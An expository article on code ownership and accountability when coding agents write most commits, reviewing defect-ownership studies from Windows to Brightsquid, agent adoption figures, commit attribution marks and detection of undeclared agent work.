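# Code ownership and accountability when AI agents write most commits

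## What it means to own code, and how much of it agents now write

Code ownership is the link between a piece of software and the people who wrote it, know it or answer for it. Software teams use it to decide whom to consult before changing a program and whom to call when it fails. Researchers have measured it mostly by counting who wrote what, and some studies have tied those counts to the number of defects. Both groups could usually assume that a person had written the code. That assumption has weakened quickly since 2025 because coding agents now do much of the writing. A coding agent is an AI system that plans and makes code changes over several steps, and it can submit the finished work under its own name or its user's.

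### One change, from task to incident

Suppose an online shop's checkout page rejects postcodes with a space in them. A team lead writes this up as an issue (a description of a task, on a list the whole team can see) and assigns it to a developer. The developer fetches the code from the repository, the project's shared store of files and their history, and edits the function that checks postcodes. The developer saves the edit as a commit, a recorded set of changes with an author name and a message such as "Accept spaces in postcodes". Git, the program that keeps this history for most projects, copies the author name from the settings on the developer's computer and doesn't verify it.

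A commit on one developer's machine affects nobody else. To get it into the shop's software, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared code base. Automated tests run, and a colleague usually reviews the request by reading the changed lines, asking questions, and approving the work or sending it back. Many repositories also have a code-owner file that lists a person or team for each folder. GitHub, which hosts a large share of software projects, automatically sends those people a review request, and a project can block the merge until one of them approves. After the merge, deployment puts the change into production, the version that customers use.

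A week later, orders start to fail, and the engineer on call for the incident has to find the cause. One obvious tool is `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file, with its author and date. This gives the engineer someone to call. Even when people write all the code, it is only a rough guide, because anyone who re-indents a file becomes the last author of every line that moved.

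A coding agent can take over the middle of this path. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as a loop. A program sends the task description to a large language model, which may reply with a call to a tool, for instance to open a file or run the tests. The program runs the tool (sometimes after asking the user's permission), adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until a reply marks the task as complete. Some developers approve every action, while others hand over a bug report and come back to a finished pull request.

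How Git credits a commit depends on the agent and its settings. Usually the developer is listed as the author, and a "Co-authored-by" line in the commit message names the agent. Less often, the agent is listed as the author. Robbes and colleagues point out that a configuration file can turn off all these marks, and the commit then looks like one the developer typed. So the engineer investigating the checkout failure may reach a developer who never read the faulty line, or may find only the name of a bot account.

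### Four meanings of "ownership"

People used the word "ownership" loosely long before agents began writing code. *A Mosaic of Perspectives* (Suomi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2025) cites a literature review that found 28 definitions of it in software research. Four meanings matter to the question of who is accountable for agent-written code.

Authorship refers to who wrote the code. Researchers usually measure it as authorship ownership, a developer's share of the commits or lines in a module (a file or a larger component). This meaning of ownership dominates the research in large part because Git keeps the data.

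Understanding is harder to observe. A person who understands the postcode check knows what it does, why it is so strict and what else would break if it changed. No standard tool records that knowledge, so teams infer it from authorship.

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and attach consequences. A code-owner file or an on-call rota assigns something close to it. A manager can quickly assign this to anyone, even someone who has never opened the code, but can't assign an understanding of it the same way. Legal rights are separate and determine who may copy, license or sell the code. For paid work, they commonly belong to the employer, whoever wrote the code.

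When people typed code by hand, the first three tended to belong to one person, and the legal rights went to that person or their employer. Writing was slow, and the writer had to read the surrounding code, try things and watch them fail, so they came away with some understanding of it. That made the author the easiest person to question and the natural one to hold to account. The author usually had felt ownership too, which is a person's sense that a piece of code is theirs. Researchers measure it by questionnaire. Suomi and colleagues take from psychology three experiences that produce this feeling: controlling a thing, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it. Writing code by hand involved all three, and Suomi and colleagues found it hard to imagine a developer who had created a large part of a system and felt no ownership of it.

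A user can direct an agent to build a whole component in a day without much of the control, knowledge or effort that this used to involve. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study by Seo and colleagues in which the feeling of ownership declined as the agent's autonomy rose.

Even before agents, one person did not always own code in all four senses. A developer who pasted a function from a question-and-answer site became its author in Git, perhaps without understanding how it worked, while some legal rights stayed with whoever had first written it. Bots such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside packages a project uses, have signed commits for years. Staff turnover was the most common case. When an engineer leaves, their name stays in the history and somebody else becomes responsible for the code, often with nobody left to ask about it.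 Suomi and colleagues summarise a study by Herzig and Nagappan, which found that test suites were less effective when their owners had already left the company. Zabardast and colleagues found that components whose official team was not the main contributor built up technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) faster than others.

In most of these older cases, a person wrote the code. The stranger who posted the function understood it, and the engineer who left presumably understood theirs. An agent can write code that no person has ever understood, in which case the team has no lost knowledge to recover.

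### How much agents write

The broadest figure for software at large comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual count of activity on its site. More than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub put the number of such requests in September at 110 million, about six times as many as in March. These figures don't measure how much a person changed the drafts before merging them, or whether they were merged at all.

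An outside estimate is somewhat lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a tracker of public pull requests on GitHub, put the agent-marked share of its sample at 32.5% as of 27 September 2026. Part of the gap is probably because GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, while Amplifying has only public ones and depends on marks that users can turn off. The most heavily used open-source projects seem to have taken up agents later. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, classes as critical. The share of pull requests there with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

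Shares of commits are safer to use than raw totals because the published totals conflict. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from the company that makes the Claude models, gives roughly one billion commits on GitHub for all of 2025. EconoTimes reports that GitHub's engineering team counted 7.38 billion in September 2026 and called that more than five times the September 2025 figure, which would put September 2025 alone at around a billion or more. The two counts must differ in what they include.

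Evidence about commits, as opposed to pull requests, comes mainly from studies of individual projects. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents and estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% had adopted one by 21 February 2026. The lower figure includes only projects with visible traces. Files that configure or instruct an agent appeared in 12.08% of projects, and 11.51% of the remainder had commits or pull requests with an agent's mark. Many projects with agent files have no marked commits, so the marks evidently miss some users. For the upper figure, the researchers therefore scaled up the number of adopters found among projects without files. The group's earlier estimate, in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), was 15% to 19% for mid-October 2025.

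A single configuration file is enough for a project to count as having adopted agents, so adoption rates reveal little about how heavily agents are used. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), a follow-up by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, gives a better measure of that. In early April 2026 the team reran the analysis on the older projects, where adoption had reached 26.46% to 32.89%, and added 12,794 projects created after late August 2025, where it was 71.83% to 76.15%. The team also graded projects by the share of commits that carried an agent's mark. Of the newer projects it graded, 41.2% had a share above a fifth, compared with 21.1% of the older ones, and a cluster of the newer projects exceeded 80%. The sample left out projects with fewer than 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough gauge of popularity), 100 commits or 5,000 lines, so throwaway experiments do not explain the result. However,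 many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, and their developers are hardly typical.

In open source, agents write most commits in some young projects and a minority in most others. At the leading AI laboratories, they write well over half the code. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code it merged to production as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because its attribution has gaps and because other software generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experiments are included. One Anthropic employee had not personally written any code for about five months.

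### Writing a change and steering it

These percentages don't measure whether a person directed the work. In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind published figures for both AI's share of code changes and how often it worked autonomously. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, AI completed 91.3% of the laboratory's internal code changes as of September, but only 11.9% of its merge requests (another name for pull requests) counted as fully autonomous. In the other 88.1%, a person set the direction, corrected the agent over several rounds or rewrote parts by hand.

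A request counted as autonomous if it had fewer than three rounds of human instruction. A change that an engineer corrected twice still falls in the autonomous group, so the share that no person touched may be smaller than 11.9%. But three rounds of instruction can consist of telling the agent three times that a test still fails, which requires no reading of the code. The 88% is good evidence that people at DeepMind were still involved in most changes, but weak evidence that they understood what they merged. Of the four meanings above, it bears more on accountability than on understanding.

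### The AIDev collection

Adoption figures provide little information about what happens to agent-written code. Much of the research on that question uses one dataset, AIDev, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. It contains 456,535 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 61,453 repositories, with a cut-off of 22 June 2025. They found the pull requests by searching GitHub for marks that each agent usually leaves. Codex starts the names of its branches (working copies of the code) with "codex/", Devin has its own bot account, and Claude Code adds a co-author line. The dataset can supply the commits, review comments and timeline for each pull request. One developer opened 164 agent-made pull requests in three days, having opened 176 without an agent over three years.

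Codex accounts for 90% of the full set, and most of the repositories are obscure, so researchers tend to use AIDev-pop, a subset limited to repositories with at least 500 stars. Its first release held 7,122 agent pull requests from 856 repositories, and Li and colleagues drew 6,628 human ones from the same repositories for comparison. A pull request counted as human if the search found no agent behind it. Requests made using an agent with its identifying marks switched off could therefore be counted as human, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

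The collection has since grown, but its popular subset is out of date. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues drew 6,774 merged agent pull requests from a later version, the newest from 30 July 2025. Only 130 of those came from Claude Code, compared with 2,834 from Codex. By late October 2026, Amplifying was tracking nearly five times as many pull requests from Claude Code as from Codex, though its Codex number is an estimate.

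## What ownership studies found about defects

Most of the research that ties authorship to defects predates coding agents, and much of it repeats or responds to a single 2011 study of Microsoft Windows, *Don't Touch My Code!* by Bird, Nagappan and colleagues. It compared who had changed each component of Windows Vista and Windows 7 with how often that component failed. Other researchers have since run similar tests on other Microsoft products, on open-source projects and at a small healthcare software company. Most found more defects in code with more contributors. They disagree about whether the division of work among contributors matters, and nobody has established why the pattern exists.

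### The Windows study

Bird and colleagues measured ownership for each binary, a compiled program file such as an .exe or .dll. A product like Windows consists of thousands of binaries. For each one, they calculated each developer's share of the changes made since the previous release. From these shares they derived four measures: the largest share held by any one developer (the top owner's share), the number of minor contributors (developers with less than 5% of the changes), the number of major contributors (those with more than 5%), and the total number of contributors.

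If one developer made 120 of a binary's 200 changes, a second made 60 and ten others made two each, the top owner's share is 60%. The binary has two major contributors and ten minor ones, for a total of twelve.

The 5% threshold isn't based on theory. Bird and colleagues got similar results with thresholds from 2% to 10%, but they studied Windows binaries, which are large and have many contributors. A 5% threshold works quite differently on small files.

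The researchers then compared the four measures with failures before and after release, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the binaries with the most contributors are nearly always the ones with the most failures, and a value of 0 means no consistent tendency either way. Wilson (2011), in *Don't Touch My Code!*, a review with the same title as the paper, reprints the results:

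| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Total contributors | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Major contributors | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Top owner's share | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Churn (amount of code changed) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
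| Size | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Bird and colleagues emphasized the number of minor contributors, which correlated with failures before release more strongly than any other measure Microsoft collected. The total number of contributors did almost exactly as well in every column of their table. The two counts probably overlap heavily, because when a binary has many contributors, few of them can each have made more than 5% of the changes.

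Minor contributors' lead over ordinary code measures also shrinks after release, when failures reach customers. In Vista, the correlation with post-release failures was 0.70 for minor contributors and 0.69 for size. In Windows 7, complexity had the strongest correlation. The Windows 7 post-release figures deserve less weight, though, because many binaries had no reported failures yet at the time of the analysis, which lowered all the correlations.

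Large binaries tend to have both more contributors and more failures, so raw correlations can't show that contributors matter independently of size. Bird and colleagues therefore used multiple linear regression. They started with a base model that predicted failures from size, churn and complexity, then added the ownership measures one at a time to test whether each explained significantly more of the variation in failures. The number of minor contributors did. Among binaries alike in size, churn and complexity, those with more minor contributors had more failures, both before and after release and in both versions of Windows.

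Other researchers had predicted failures using networks that linked developers to the binaries they had changed. When Bird and colleagues deleted the minor contributors' links from such a network, the predictions became much worse. This result is weaker evidence than it seems if minor contributors account for most of the links, since deleting most of a network would harm almost any prediction based on it.

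The paper ends with three recommendations. Reviewers should examine minor contributors' changes more closely. Developers who plan a small change to an unfamiliar binary should first discuss it with someone experienced in it. Testers should give priority to components without a strong owner. The first two assume that a small share of the changes indicates low expertise, although the share doesn't measure what people knew.

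### Open-source projects

Some evidence that the result might not hold for other projects came before the 2011 paper. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), a technical report by the same five researchers, covered Vista, the Eclipse programming environment and the Firefox browser. The link between ownership and failures was strongest in Vista, weaker in Eclipse and weakest in Firefox. The researchers suggested that team size matters more and ownership levels less in projects run in a more open-source style.

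*Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, 2014) tested seven open-source Java systems, including the search library Lucene and JDT, Eclipse's set of Java tools. The study counted only faults found after release. It analysed single files and packages (Java's folders of related files) separately, each with contributions from either the last release cycle or the project's whole history. For packages over the last release cycle, the correlation between minor contributors and faults ranged from 0.27 to 0.77, and exceeded 0.5 in only three of the seven systems. For files, it never exceeded 0.45.

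Foucault and colleagues then controlled for module size with partial correlation, which measures how strongly two quantities are related after removing the influence of a third. In JDT, at package level over the last release, the correlation between ownership and faults fell from 0.77 to 0.47. In four of the seven systems, it was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that no relationship remains between ownership and faults in modules of similar size.

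That claim is stronger than their results support. JDT, Ant and Lucene kept significant correlations, between 0.33 and 0.47. When the window covered the whole history, five of the seven systems kept significant correlations, between 0.24 and 0.41. Foucault and colleagues also acknowledge that some systems had too few packages for a reliable test. Size seems to account for a good part of the link in these systems, but not clearly all of it.

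The choice of time window could reverse a result. In Equinox, another part of Eclipse, packages with a dominant owner had more faults when the researchers looked at the last release (0.60) and fewer when they looked at the whole history (−0.49). One likely cause is that many packages were not changed during the short window, so they had neither an owner nor many faults.

Another weakness of the 2014 data was that most of the projects kept their history in Subversion, an older alternative to Git that records who saved a change to the repository but not who wrote it. When a core developer applied an outsider's patch, the core developer got the credit, so some minor contributors were missing from the data. Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, avoided this by choosing seven projects that used Git, including Rails,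 jQuery and Mono. They also stopped using software to match commits to bug reports, and identified bug fixes by reading the commits on each project's maintenance branch.

With the better data, the number of minor contributors correlated with defects in all seven projects, at 0.56 to 0.80. However, it also correlated with the number of developers at 0.896 to 0.996, so the researchers dropped it as redundant. They then used a regression method that divides the explained variation among the remaining predictors. In every project, the strongest predictor was lines of code, the number of changes or the number of developers. The top owner's share added almost nothing in five of the seven.

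### Files at Microsoft and Brightsquid

In *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015) returned to Microsoft and measured ownership of files and directories across six releases of Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. They argued that managers could do little with the original study's finding about binaries, because splitting binaries to give each a clear owner would break the product's architecture. A binary with no dominant owner may also contain hundreds of files that each have one.

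Most of these files had only one or two contributors per release, so a 5% threshold would have classed almost nobody as a minor contributor. Greiler and colleagues instead counted anyone with less than half the changes to a file as minor. By that definition, the number of minor contributors to a file correlated with its number of bug fixes in every product, at 0.26 to 0.50. For directories, the percentage of contributors who were minor correlated more strongly with bug fixes, at 0.51 to 0.69. Files without a majority owner had on average about six times as many bugs as files with one.

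Greiler and colleagues also trained a model to use ownership data alone to identify files with at least one bug. About three-quarters of the files it flagged did have a bug, but it typically missed more than 60% of the buggy files. A second model that used only the number of edits did far worse, and they inferred that ownership was not just a stand-in for activity. This comparison is hard to rely on because the second model's precision (the proportion of flagged items that really had bugs) is exactly 0.19 for every product, for both files and directories, which is an odd coincidence.

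In *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams*, Koana, Le and colleagues (2024) found what looks like the opposite of the Windows study's result. They analysed nine projects at Brightsquid, a Canadian company that makes secure messaging software for clinics. Across the projects' files, the average correlation with bugs was only 0.17 for minor contributors, compared with 0.68 for major contributors and −0.63 for the top owner's share.

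They also write in their abstract that the total number of developers had no strong link with bugs, but this seems to be a mistake. In the results, the number of developers has a correlation of 0.69 with bugs, and the weak correlation, 0.28, is for the number of times developers modified the file.

Much of the contrast with Windows probably comes from the 5% threshold. A file needs more than 20 changes before anyone can have made less than 5% of them. Seven of the nine Brightsquid projects had fewer than 100 files and at most 555 commits, so on many files anyone who contributed at all would have counted as major. The number of major contributors is then nearly the same as the total number of contributors, the reverse of what happened in the 2015 open-source projects. When Koana and colleagues raised the threshold to 50%, the average correlation for minor contributors rose from 0.17 to 0.47.

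Koana and colleagues also repeated the regression test. Size, churn and complexity explained an average of 58% of the variation in bugs, and adding minor contributors to the model raised this to 66%. More than half of the gain came from one project with two developers.

Set side by side, the correlations look like this. Ranges run across the projects in a study, and the Brightsquid figures are averages.

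| Study and unit | Minor contributors | All contributors | Top owner's share | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and colleagues: binaries, Vista after release | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.49 | 0.69 |
| Foucault and colleagues, 2014: packages, last release | 0.27 to 0.77 | 0.33 to 0.74 | −0.52 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| Foucault and colleagues, 2015: modules | 0.56 to 0.80 | 0.42 to 0.85 | −0.62 to −0.02 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
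| Greiler and colleagues: files, 50% threshold | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.49 | −0.48 to −0.25 | not given |
| Koana and colleagues: files, 5% threshold | 0.17 | 0.69 | −0.63 | 0.30 |

The results for the total number of contributors are the most consistent. The value of also separating minor from major contributors depends largely on the size of the code unit and where the researchers set the threshold.

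Other findings on the number of contributors are also mixed. Greiler and colleagues cite a study of Linux by Meneely and Williams in which files changed by more than nine developers were 16 times as likely to have a security flaw. They also cite a study by Weyuker and colleagues in which knowing the number of developers improved defect predictions only moderately. *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (2023) cites research on the top owner's share by Rajapaksha and colleagues, who found that in nine open-source systems a share above 85% was associated with a lower risk that a file was defective.

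### Lines or commits

All of these studies assign ownership based on who changed a module. In *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, Rahman and Devanbu (2011) instead used version history to trace who wrote the code fragments that developers later repaired to fix bugs. The faulty fragments were more often the work of one developer than of several.

Suomi and colleagues read this as contradicting the Windows study. Both results can be true, because a fragment is much smaller than a binary. A ten-line function usually has one author even if fifty people have worked on the binary that contains it, and that author may well be a minor contributor to the binary. Rahman and Devanbu's other main result is consistent with this. According to Aranda's (2011) summary in *Ownership, Experience, and Defects*, developers with more experience of a file introduced fewer defects, while general experience in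 the project made no difference. Rahman and Devanbu therefore suggested aiming quality control at changes by single developers who are new to a file, which is close to the advice in the Windows paper.

Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2024), in *Code Ownership*, compared commit-based and line-based measures of who owns a file, using 25 releases of seven open-source systems. The first counted each developer's commits to the file during one release cycle, and the second counted the lines that `git blame` credited to each developer in the released version. In the typical file, the two methods had between 0% and 40% of their developers in common, depending on the system.

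Some of the mismatch follows from the definitions. A developer who wrote most of a file years ago still owns those lines but has no commits in the current cycle. A developer who makes twenty small corrections has many commits but owns few lines. Someone who rewrites a colleague's code takes over the lines, while the colleague keeps the commits.

Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn then built models to predict defective files from the ownership measures plus 59 other measures of the code and its history, after removing measures that overlapped too much. The commit-based share was the top predictor, followed by the number of major contributors by commits. The line-based share ranked sixth. They recommend measuring ownership by commits when planning quality work and by lines for accountability, such as establishing who wrote something.

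The commit measure may predict defects partly because it separates changed files from unchanged ones, regardless of ownership. Depending on the system, between 19% and 67% of the files had no changes in the release cycle, and typically only about 2% of those had a defect after release, so this separation alone will predict defects fairly well. The models did include other measures of activity, so it is unlikely to be the full explanation.

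### Why more contributors might mean more defects

The Windows recommendations were based on the assumption that occasional contributors may not know a module well enough to change it safely. Rahman and Devanbu's result is the best support for this, because they compared experience with the file to general experience. *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* adds evidence about resolution time rather than defects. Developers with only a marginal share of the code took longer to resolve issues in low-quality source code, where missing knowledge should matter most.

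In 2015, Foucault and colleagues came close to directly testing whether ignorance of the code causes defects. They split minor contributors into insiders, who were major contributors elsewhere in the same project, and outsiders, who were minor everywhere. Outsiders made up 50% to 79% of all developers in the open-source projects, whereas most Windows developers were major contributors to at least one binary. If ignorance causes defects, the number of outsiders might be expected to correlate with bugs more closely than the total number of minor contributors. Neither the number of outsiders nor the number of insiders did. The test isn't decisive, because if only experience with the specific file helps, as Rahman and Devanbu found, an insider working outside their usual area is nearly as ignorant as an outsider. Commit counts also miss people who learned a module by reviewing changes to it.

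Coordination is the second candidate. When more people work on a module, two of them are more likely to make incompatible assumptions or to each leave a check to the other. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) offers some support. Measures of how work was spread across the organisation were more accurate predictors of which Vista binaries would fail than churn, complexity or earlier bugs. Greiler and colleagues found much less support. They estimated how many teams were involved in a file by counting the managers whose staff had changed it, and in most of the releases this count correlated with bugs more weakly than the number of individual contributors did. One would expect the reverse if the defects came mainly from communication problems between teams.

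The number of major contributors is another way to distinguish the two explanations. Major contributors know the module, so if defects come from a lack of knowledge, there is little reason to expect more defects in modules with more major contributors. If defects come from coordination problems, there is reason to expect more, since several people who each do a lot of work have a lot to coordinate. The evidence is split. Having more major contributors correlated with more failures in Vista (0.26 before release) and fewer in Windows 7 (−0.40). The correlations were all positive in the projects from Foucault and colleagues' 2015 study, ranging from 0.04 to 0.68. None of these figures is adjusted for size.

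The open-source advocate Eric Raymond had earlier argued that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", so more people should mean fewer defects because somebody will notice each one. This could be true even if coordination is also a problem. It would also make defect counts harder to interpret, since extra people who find extra bugs raise the number of recorded defects without making the code worse.

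The remaining possibility is that the code itself explains both the number of contributors and the defects. Large, busy or badly designed code needs more work, which brings in more people, and it has more defects regardless of who does the work. Microsoft engineers described this happening when Greiler and colleagues asked them why some files had no strong owner. They mentioned bug fixing, restructuring by another team, handovers, and design flaws that forced several teams to edit the same file. In at least the cases of bug fixing and design flaws, problems in the code brought in the contributors. At Brightsquid, major contributors mostly worked on core functions, which get more testing and use, so people had more chances to find bugs there.

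Timing rules out some versions of the objection that defects attract contributors. Failures after release can't have attracted the people who worked on a binary before release. Failures before release can, because they occur in the same months as the commits, and every fix is itself a commit, sometimes by a newcomer. The strongest figures in the Windows study, 0.86 and 0.93, are from before release, so they are the most open to this objection. Greiler and colleagues left bug-fixing commits out of their ownership counts and got very similar results when they put them back, so the fixes alone probably don't create the link. But a module that was troublesome in one release is often troublesome in the next, and counting contributors before defects doesn't correct for that.

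Statistical controls have a similar limit. They can show that size, churn and complexity, as measured, don't explain the whole link between ownership and defects in Windows, but they can't adjust for things nobody recorded, such as task difficulty, deadline pressure or poor module design. Controlling for size can also hide part of the harm done by extra contributors, if they write extra code and that code contains defects. None of the studies assigned developers to modules at random or compared the same module before and after a deliberate change of owner. Without such a comparison, it's hard to tell whether the defects come from contributors' lack of knowledge, poor coordination or a module that was already troubled, because all three would produce roughly the same correlations.

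The practical recommendations differ in how much they depend on why weak ownership predicts defects. Sending testers first to components without a strong owner makes sense whatever the reason, although component size or the number of changes would often be just as good a guide. Closer review by an expert helps most if the contributor lacks knowledge that the expert has. Reorganising a team so that each module has one dominant author makes sense only if the spread of authorship itself causes the defects.

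Greiler and colleagues warned against imposing strong ownership without understanding its effects, because it stops knowledge from spreading. The Office team deliberately discouraged it. Its engineers worked on many different files, and an expert in each area had to know about and approve the changes. The team worried about finding files that several people had been changing without anyone planning it, because it could be unclear who was responsible for them. It was not concerned about files it knew several people shared. Both kinds of file can have the same number of authors.

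## What happens to ownership measures when the author is an agent

Every measure in those studies depends on assigning each commit to somebody. When a coding agent wrote the commit, the researcher has to decide whom to credit, and that choice can change the result more than any difference in the code.

Suppose a module has 100 commits. An agent wrote 70 of them, Ana wrote 12, Ben wrote 6, and four other developers wrote 3 each. The agent's logs show who prompted it: Ana and Ben for 10 of its commits each, and 25 people who had never worked on the module for 2 each. Ownership then depends on what happens to the agent's 70 commits:

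| Treatment of the agent's commits | Top owner's share | Major contributors | Minor contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the agent as an author | 70% (the agent) | 3 | 4 |
| Credit the people who prompted it | 22% (Ana) | 2 | 29 |
| Drop the commits | 40% (Ana) | 6 | 0 |

The Windows study found that modules with more minor contributors had more failures. A tester who relied on that finding would check this module early if the agent's commits were credited to the people who prompted them, and late if those commits weren't counted, even though the code is the same.

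Counting the agent as an author assumes that it resembles a developer who has changed a module 70 times and learned from it. This assumption fits poorly when the agent starts each session with no memory of the last. Commits under the agent's name may also come from several different models, because the company behind the agent can replace the model and keep the name.

Crediting the prompters assumes that asking for a change teaches a person about as much as writing it. This might be nearly true of Ana if she planned the change and read the result closely, but one of the 25 newcomers may have pasted in an error message and merged whatever the agent returned.

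Anyone who drops the commits assumes that the remaining 30 are a fair guide to who knows the whole module. Dropping them also makes the 5% threshold almost meaningless, as with the small files at Brightsquid. Five per cent of 30 commits is 1.5, so only a developer with a single commit could count as minor.

### Whose name goes on the commit

In practice, ownership figures often depend on how the agent labels its commits. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified Devin, Cursor, Google's Jules and GitHub's Copilot agent by the accounts they commit from, but had to look for Claude Code in the co-author lines of commit messages. A script that reads only Git's author field will therefore count Devin as a developer and credit most of Claude Code's work to whoever ran it. If the team in the example switched from Devin to Claude Code, its ownership figures could move from the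 top row of the table to the middle one even if everyone worked as before.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found 850,157 Claude Code commits in the October 2025 version of World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories. Only 28,154 of them (3.3%) had Claude's own account as the author. The total is probably somewhat too high, since only 75% of a hand-checked sample of commits matched by message, covering several agents, were correct. Applying that rate to Claude Code would still leave the share below 5%.

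Other agents leave different traces. Replit's agent writes "Generated by Replit" in the commit message, and Aider adds "(aider)" to the developer's name, so a script that doesn't remove the suffix will count the developer as a new person. Some tools leave only a configuration file.

Merging can remove the marks that identify an agent's commits. Many projects use squash merging, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one. Khosravani and Mockus could find only 843 commits by OpenAI's Codex, although the AIDev collection has 814,522 of its pull requests, and they attribute the gap to squash merging.

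Settings also affect which commits are marked as an agent's work. Users can turn the marks off, and Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text. They also note that in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, the default for naming Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases. A rise in agent-marked commits may therefore partly reflect a new default.

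Some people disclose their use of AI but not in a form that a script can count. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 commits by students on a prototyping course and found no AI co-author lines, although it did find AI use described in prose. Searching commit messages for the names of AI tools, on the other hand, counts too many commits. In *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025), 31% of 13,617 commits that named an AI tool clearly credited it with the work, while 68% only mentioned it, as in "add Copilot support".

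Even an accurate co-author line doesn't show how much each author contributed. The open-source project picoclaw requires contributors to state whether their code is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written, according to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026). An ownership measure could use those categories to divide the credit, but Git has no field for them.

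### Detecting undeclared agent work

If the marks are missing, a researcher can try to recognise the agent from its style. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier to tell five agents apart and reached an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision with recall (the proportion of real cases found). Every pull request in the test came from an agent, so the test did not measure how well the method separates agents from people.

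In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) tested whether agents' pull requests could be distinguished from humans' after the agents' names, links and credit lines were removed. On a sample with equal numbers of each, the F1 score was 0.89. Detection relied mostly on the descriptions and commit messages, since the code alone gave only 0.65. Ghaleb also found that 334 of the 6,618 pull requests labeled as human in AIDev, or 5%, contained an explicit sign of AI authorship.

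Agent authorship is harder to detect in single commits. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the agents' marks and tested several detectors. The best detector scored a random agent commit higher than a random human commit about 86% of the time, but only 33.2% of the commits it flagged had originally carried an agent's mark.

The two results are compatible because agent commits were rare, at 5.9% of the total. A detector that catches 80% of agent commits and wrongly flags 10% of human ones would be correct in 89% of its flags on a sample with equal numbers of each. Among 1,000 commits of which 59 are the agent's, it would correctly flag 47 and wrongly flag 94, so only a third of its flags would be correct. In a project where agents write 40% of commits, 84% would be correct. Detection should therefore become more useful as agents write a larger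 share of commits, provided their style stays recognisable.

Agents' style may well not stay recognisable. Horikawa and colleagues found that the main clue was message length. The median was 73 words for Claude Code, compared with 10 for people in the same repositories. One detector that had not been trained on Claude Code did little better than chance at recognising it. Another detector's score for recognising Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months (0.5 is chance), as fewer Copilot commits carried a standard merge template.

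The false alarms are also a problem for ownership measures because developers who write long, careful commit messages are more likely to have their work wrongly credited to an agent. But some apparent false alarms may be real agent commits whose marks someone had removed, so the true precision is probably higher than 33%.

Commit history cannot always show how much of the code AI wrote. In one dispute, the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, because it looked AI-generated. The contributor replied that AI had only provided autocompletion. The commits were not labeled as an agent's work, and Horikawa and colleagues concluded that the available evidence could not resolve the disagreement.

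### The truck factor

Teams also use authorship to estimate how much they would suffer if developers left. One such estimate, the truck factor, is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave most of a project's files without an expert. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) reports that in 2016 Avelino and colleagues found a truck factor of two or less in about two-thirds of 133 popular repositories.

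*The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (Cury and Avelino, 2025) describes the algorithm for computing the truck factor. The algorithm scores each developer on each file and treats the high scorers as that file's experts. It then repeatedly removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, until more than half the files have no expert left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

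In a hypothetical project with ten files, Ana is an expert on files 1 to 6, Ben on files 5 to 9, and Carla on file 10. Removing Ana leaves files 1 to 4 without an expert, which is fewer than half of the files. Removing Ben as well leaves nine files without one, so the truck factor is two.

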